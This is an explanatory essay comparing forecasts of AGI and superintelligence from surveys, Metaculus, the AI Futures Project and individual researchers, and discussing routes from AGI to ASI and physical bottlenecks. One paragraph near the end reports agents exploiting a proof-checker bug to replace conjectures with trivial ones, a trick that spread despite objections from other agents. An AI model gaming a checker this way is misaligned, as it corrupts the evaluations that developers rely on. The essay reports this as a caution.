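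*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey with a much lower bar than the 2016 survey, which required machines to do every task. In the 2019 survey, they had to do only 90% of economically relevant tasks, each better than the median person paid to do it. The last tenth of tasks could well be the hardest, so the forecast date should have been earlier, but it was 2060, almost the same as in the 2016 survey. The researchers surveyed seem to have been answering a vaguer question about when AI would be roughly as good as people, and the word "occupation" changed their answers more than the difference between 90% and 100% did.

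### A model car on Metaculus

Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, has much more precise questions about AGI. Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, set four conditions for a single system to meet:

- pass a two-hour Turing test in which the judges try hard to unmask it and can send pictures and sound as well as text;
- average at least 90% on a large set of exam questions from many academic subjects, with at least 75% in each;
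- solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt;
- control a robot that assembles a 1:8 scale model of a 1979 Ferrari racing car, or something equivalent, from instructions written for people.

The exam and programming conditions date from before ChatGPT and should be easy for the leading models of late 2026. The model car is much harder and is closer to furniture assembly, which Rivière and Denain put at the bottom of their scale in February 2026.

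However, one successful demonstration is enough. If a robot had a 1% chance of completing the car on each attempt, a company that tried a hundred times would have a 63% chance of at least one success. That success would meet the condition, even though the robot would be too unreliable to use in a toy factory. This condition is much easier to meet than those in the survey questions, which require machines to do the work better and more cheaply than people.

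A companion question is about "weakly general" AI and does not involve a robot. The system must pass an easier Turing test, a test of common-sense reasoning about pronouns, and the mathematics section of an American college entrance exam. It must also learn the old video game *Montezuma's Revenge* in less than 100 hours of play. The table gives the median forecasts.

| Question | October 2025 | Second half of 2026 |
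|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI, no robot | August 2027 | September 2027 |
| General AI, including the model car | October 2033 | November 2030 |

In about a year, the gap between the two dates shrank from just over six years to just over three. The date for the general question, which includes the robot, moved nearly three years closer, while the date for the weak question hardly changed. The gap can't be attributed to the robot alone, because the general question also has a harder Turing test. The weak question's date may have stalled because someone has to organise a suitable Turing test and have one system attempt all four parts, and AI companies have little reason to spend time on an old video game.

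Forecasts for the model-car question vary widely, with the middle half running from March 2028 to October 2036. The newer figures come from a copy of the page saved between July and October, so they may not reflect the robot trials with Astra and cannot reflect those in November.

Metaculus also asks how long superintelligence will take to follow weakly general AI. The median forecast is 28.1 months, and the middle half of forecasts range from about eight months to almost ten years. Adding 28 months to September 2027, the forecast date for weakly general AI, gives January 2030, ten months before forecasters expect AI to assemble the model car. Medians do not strictly add up in this way, and only 357 people answered the question about the interval, compared with about 1,800 for each of the others. But if a superintelligence has to beat people at virtually everything, including assembling model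 cars, these forecasts are hard to reconcile. They make more sense if the forecasters imagine a superintelligence that cannot do physical tasks.

### Forecasts from late 2026

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project sharply shortened its forecasts. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027, provided there is no substantial deliberate slowdown. This milestone concerns one computer-based occupation and is reached when an AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

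They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at "virtually all tasks" before 2028. Elsewhere they describe the same system as able to automate all white-collar work, which doesn't include plumbing or nursing. Their evidence concerns research and software, so the narrower description probably fits their forecast better.

Their biggest single reason was a report by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On a multiplicative scale, that gives a speed-up from AI of

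$$2^{0.8} \approx 1.74$$

which is close to the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues use. METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3. With the same 80% share, the bottom of that range gives only 1.2.

They were surprised by the estimate too, because in August even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November. The mismatch could mean that either the model or the rough estimate was wrong, and they mostly blamed the model. They also used several other methods, which put the arrival of the superhuman researcher between February 2027 and mid-2028. These results seem to broadly agree, but two of the methods rely on employees' reports of how much AI helps them or on Anthropic's own figures for automation, so an error in what companies believe about their own productivity would affect more than one result.

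The group's earlier updates show how quickly its views change. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared events with *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which superintelligence arrives during 2027. It found in February 2026 that measured progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure the group raised to about 75% in July. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the forecasters' dates had hardly changed. The large jump came less than three months later. Frequent revision is sensible when evidence arrives quickly, but the November dates are likely to change too.

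Others made forecasts that autumn about different levels of AI. Digg reported on 25 November that Legg saw a 65% chance of Minimal AGI (typical human cognitive ability) before 2028, an estimate he called provisional. In October, The Free Press Journal reported that Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years. By AGI he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and he has suggested testing whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity. Genewein and colleagues, who work for him, quote a version of this as a test for superintelligence.

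The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote on 13 November that he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. In a debate on Patel's podcast two weeks later, Erdil gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. He also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

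The table arranges these forecasts by comparison group, starting with the least demanding.

| Compared with | Tasks | Who | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical people | Cognitive | Legg | 65% before 2028 |
| Fixed pass marks | Four tests on a screen | Metaculus | Median September 2027 |
| Fixed pass marks | Three tests on a screen and a model car | Metaculus | Median November 2030 |
| Human workers | All work | Erdil | Median 2040 |
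| The full range of human ability | Cognitive | Hassabis | Between late 2028 and late 2029 |
| The best AI researchers | AI research | Lifland and colleagues | Likely in 2027 |
| The best AI researchers | AI research | Patel | Within a couple of years |
| The best experts | Every field | Patel | By 2030 |
| Top experts | Virtually all tasks, or all white-collar work | Lifland and colleagues | 35–65% before 2028 |
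| Any human expert | Not specified | Erdil | About 20% before 2029, through an intelligence explosion |

Some forecasts appear to disagree only because they are about different tasks. Legg's 65% chance before 2028 is compatible with Erdil's forecast of 2040, because a machine could do everything a typical person does at a desk long before machines can do all the work in hospitals and on building sites.

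Erdil and the AI Futures Project really disagree, because both forecast AI that beats top experts, and Erdil gives it a lower probability even though he allows a year longer. They disagree about whether AI that speeds up AI research will keep improving itself or whether something else will soon hold it back.

### From AGI to ASI

How long superintelligence takes to follow AGI depends on how AGI is defined and on which weakness machines overcome last. Under a strict definition such as Legg's, one ordinary weakness, such as forgetting instructions after a few days, can keep a system from counting as an AGI. By the time it qualifies, it may already be far above human level at mathematics, programming and much else, so the step to superintelligence could be short. Under a definition that requires only "most" tasks, the same system would have counted as an AGI years earlier, and the interval would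 be that much longer.

Genewein and colleagues describe four ways in which AI could go from one to the other, and several of them could happen at once. The most predictable is to keep scaling up. Chips give about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar each year, spending on them has grown about 2.5 times a year, and better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given result by a factor of about three. Together that makes

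$$1.5 \times 2.5 \times 3 = 11.25$$

or roughly a tenfold increase a year in what they call effective compute. After ten years at that rate, the factor would be ten billion. How much ability this would buy is uncertain, since each further gain may need far more computation than the last.

AI could also reach superintelligence through a new kind of algorithm, which is nearly impossible to forecast, or through many AGIs working together. A research institute can solve problems that no single member could, and a group of AGIs might do the same even if none of them were a genius. Such a group could grow within hours, and each member could in effect talk to all the others. But human organisations benefit from members who know different things, and it is unclear how much a million copies of the same model would gain from talking to one another.

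The last route is recursive improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. Whether it leads to an explosion depends on how quickly each round follows the one before. Suppose the first doubling of some measure of ability takes a year. If every doubling takes a year, ten take ten years. If each takes half as long as the one before, all ten take less than two years. If each takes 50% longer than the one before, they take about 113 years. Nobody has enough data to tell which case applies, and the three are hard to distinguish early on. Lifland and colleagues cite a simple model in which superintelligence arrives in about a year, but the model assumes that software improvements alone can sustain the acceleration.

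Research usually gets harder as a field matures. For example, keeping up the historical rate of improvement in computer chips now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Genewein and colleagues reply that an AI company could increase its number of artificial researchers 18-fold with little more than a year of growth in effective compute. They acknowledge that this assumes spending on chips also keeps growing. With a fixed budget, effective compute would grow by a factor of $1.5 \times 3 = 4.5$ a year, and the same increase would take almost two years, which is still much faster than training people.

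They list six other factors that could slow progress. High-quality human text may run out later this decade, although models can produce some of their own training data. The money, energy and chips for further scaling may also run out, which would matter much less if progress comes from better algorithms than if it depends on scaling. Today's neural networks may not be enough. Governments or companies may deliberately slow development after an accident or a public backlash, though competition between countries works against this.

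Models that learn from human writing may also be limited to human concepts, a limit Genewein and colleagues call the abstraction barrier. They suggest that a model trained only on writing from before Newton would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity, because it would lack calculus and the idea of universal gravitation. The mathematical proofs of autumn 2026 do not show whether models can overcome this barrier, since a machine can prove a very hard theorem using concepts that people already had.

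The remaining difficulty is telling whether a change to a self-improving system was an improvement, which gets harder once people can no longer judge its answers. In one reported experiment, a group of agents had to prove increasingly difficult conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a conjecture with a trivial one, and the trick spread through the group. Some agents objected, tried to warn the organisers and staged a boycott, but they could not stop the others. If scores from this checker had guided the development of the next model, they would have rewarded cheating. Evaluation should be easiest in mathematics, where a sound checker can catch false proofs, and hardest in work such as management, where good results may take years to appear.

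### Would slow physical work delay superintelligence?

Clumsy robots need not delay superintelligence much, because people can do the physical work. Technicians can already run experiments and build chip factories, and they could carry out better designs produced by a machine. But a chip factory takes years to build even with skilled workers, and even perfectly dexterous robots would have to wait for cell cultures to grow.

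A simple formula shows how much this can matter. Suppose a fraction $f$ of a research project consists of waiting for the physical world, and a machine does all the rest $s$ times as fast as people. The whole project then speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{f + (1 - f)/s}$$

If waiting takes up 30% of the project, a machine that thinks a thousand times as fast finishes only about 3.3 times as fast. If waiting takes up 10%, the machine finishes 9.9 times as fast, and even faster thinking cannot raise that above ten.

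Genewein and colleagues require an ASI to outperform large groups of experts in a tenth of the time or less. Faster thinking alone cannot meet that requirement on any project in which people spend more than 10% of the time waiting for experiments. The machine would also have to run fewer experiments, for instance by choosing better ones. That is plausible, since much human research tests ideas that turn out to be wrong, but it is a different ability from thinking fast.

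Physical work would delay superintelligence itself if the machines need new chips to improve, or if they can form new concepts only by testing them against the world. Genewein and colleagues think that in the second case the growth of intelligence could slow to the pace of laboratory science. If better software is enough, physical work would delay only the effects of superintelligence. A system could be far better than any person at mathematics, law and programming for years before it produced many new medicines or factories.

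Whether physical work counts also depends on the definition. Under *Levels of AGI*, a system that cannot load a washing machine can still qualify as superintelligent. Genewein and colleagues' definition seems to include laundry, but they leave forecasts of robotics out of their analysis, so their discussion of how soon ASI could follow AGI is mainly about cognitive tasks.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

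The 2016 survey included 32 specific milestones, some of which can now be checked. The researchers surveyed gave even odds that by about 2022 a robot would fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical clothes-shop employee. That forecast was at least four years too early, because in early 2026 Physical Intelligence's robots could fold most T-shirts but were still far slower than a person when a shirt was inside out.

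Researchers in the same survey gave even odds that by about 2060 a machine could routinely, and without help, choose and prove theorems good enough for the top mathematics journals. In October 2026 Claude found the core of its 3-SAT algorithm with no human input. A strict judge might want more such results before calling this routine, but the forecast was probably three decades too late. The researchers had also expected machines to write a good high-school essay by 2026, and language models could do that several years earlier.

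These errors are in the direction Moravec's observation would suggest: machines took longer than forecast to do a task most people can do, and less time to do one that hardly anyone can. Early researchers made a similar mistake when they expected vision to follow soon after algebra. The researchers in 2016, however, already knew about Moravec's paradox and still underestimated how long it would take machines to do laundry.

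Three milestones out of 32 are a small sample, so adjusting other forecasts because of them could easily go too far. The most striking milestones also attract attention, which is Narayanan's complaint about the paradox in general. Some forecasts about physical tasks have been too pessimistic. Robots did most of Holson's first fifteen chores within months, much sooner than he had expected, and he knew far more about robots than most of the people in the survey. Adding five years to every forecast about manual tasks would have made the laundry forecast more accurate but Holson's less accurate.

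Forecasts of AGI itself are harder to check because hardly any have reached their date. Sarma and colleagues identify this as a basic weakness of the field. A weather forecaster says "65% chance of rain" hundreds of times, so anyone can count how often it rained, but AGI can arrive at most once. If one person gives it a 65% chance before 2028 and another gives it 20%, its arrival before then would be evidence for the first forecaster by a factor of $65/20$, or 3.25. Otherwise, the evidence would favor the second by a factor of $80/35$, or about 2.3. Either result should change a reader's trust in them only somewhat.

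Forecasts from several methods have moved towards earlier dates, which Sarma and colleagues consider a stronger signal than any single date. The methods are not fully independent, though, because survey respondents, Metaculus users and modellers all read about the same new AI systems. Some of the inputs, such as growth in computing power, are easier to measure than AGI. For planning, Sarma and colleagues recommend treating forecasts as scenarios to prepare for, as defence planners prepare for a war they think unlikely, and asking how different policies would change the dates.

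A change in policy could also prevent the most dramatic forecasts from being tested. Lifland and colleagues' dates assume no substantial slowdown, but the same article calls for a pause or a much slower pace. If companies took that advice and superhuman AI did not exist by 2028, we could not tell whether the forecast was right. Even if nobody slows down, someone will have to decide on 1 January 2028 whether Minimal AGI exists. People may disagree about that, since Huang had already announced the arrival of AGI twice in 2026.
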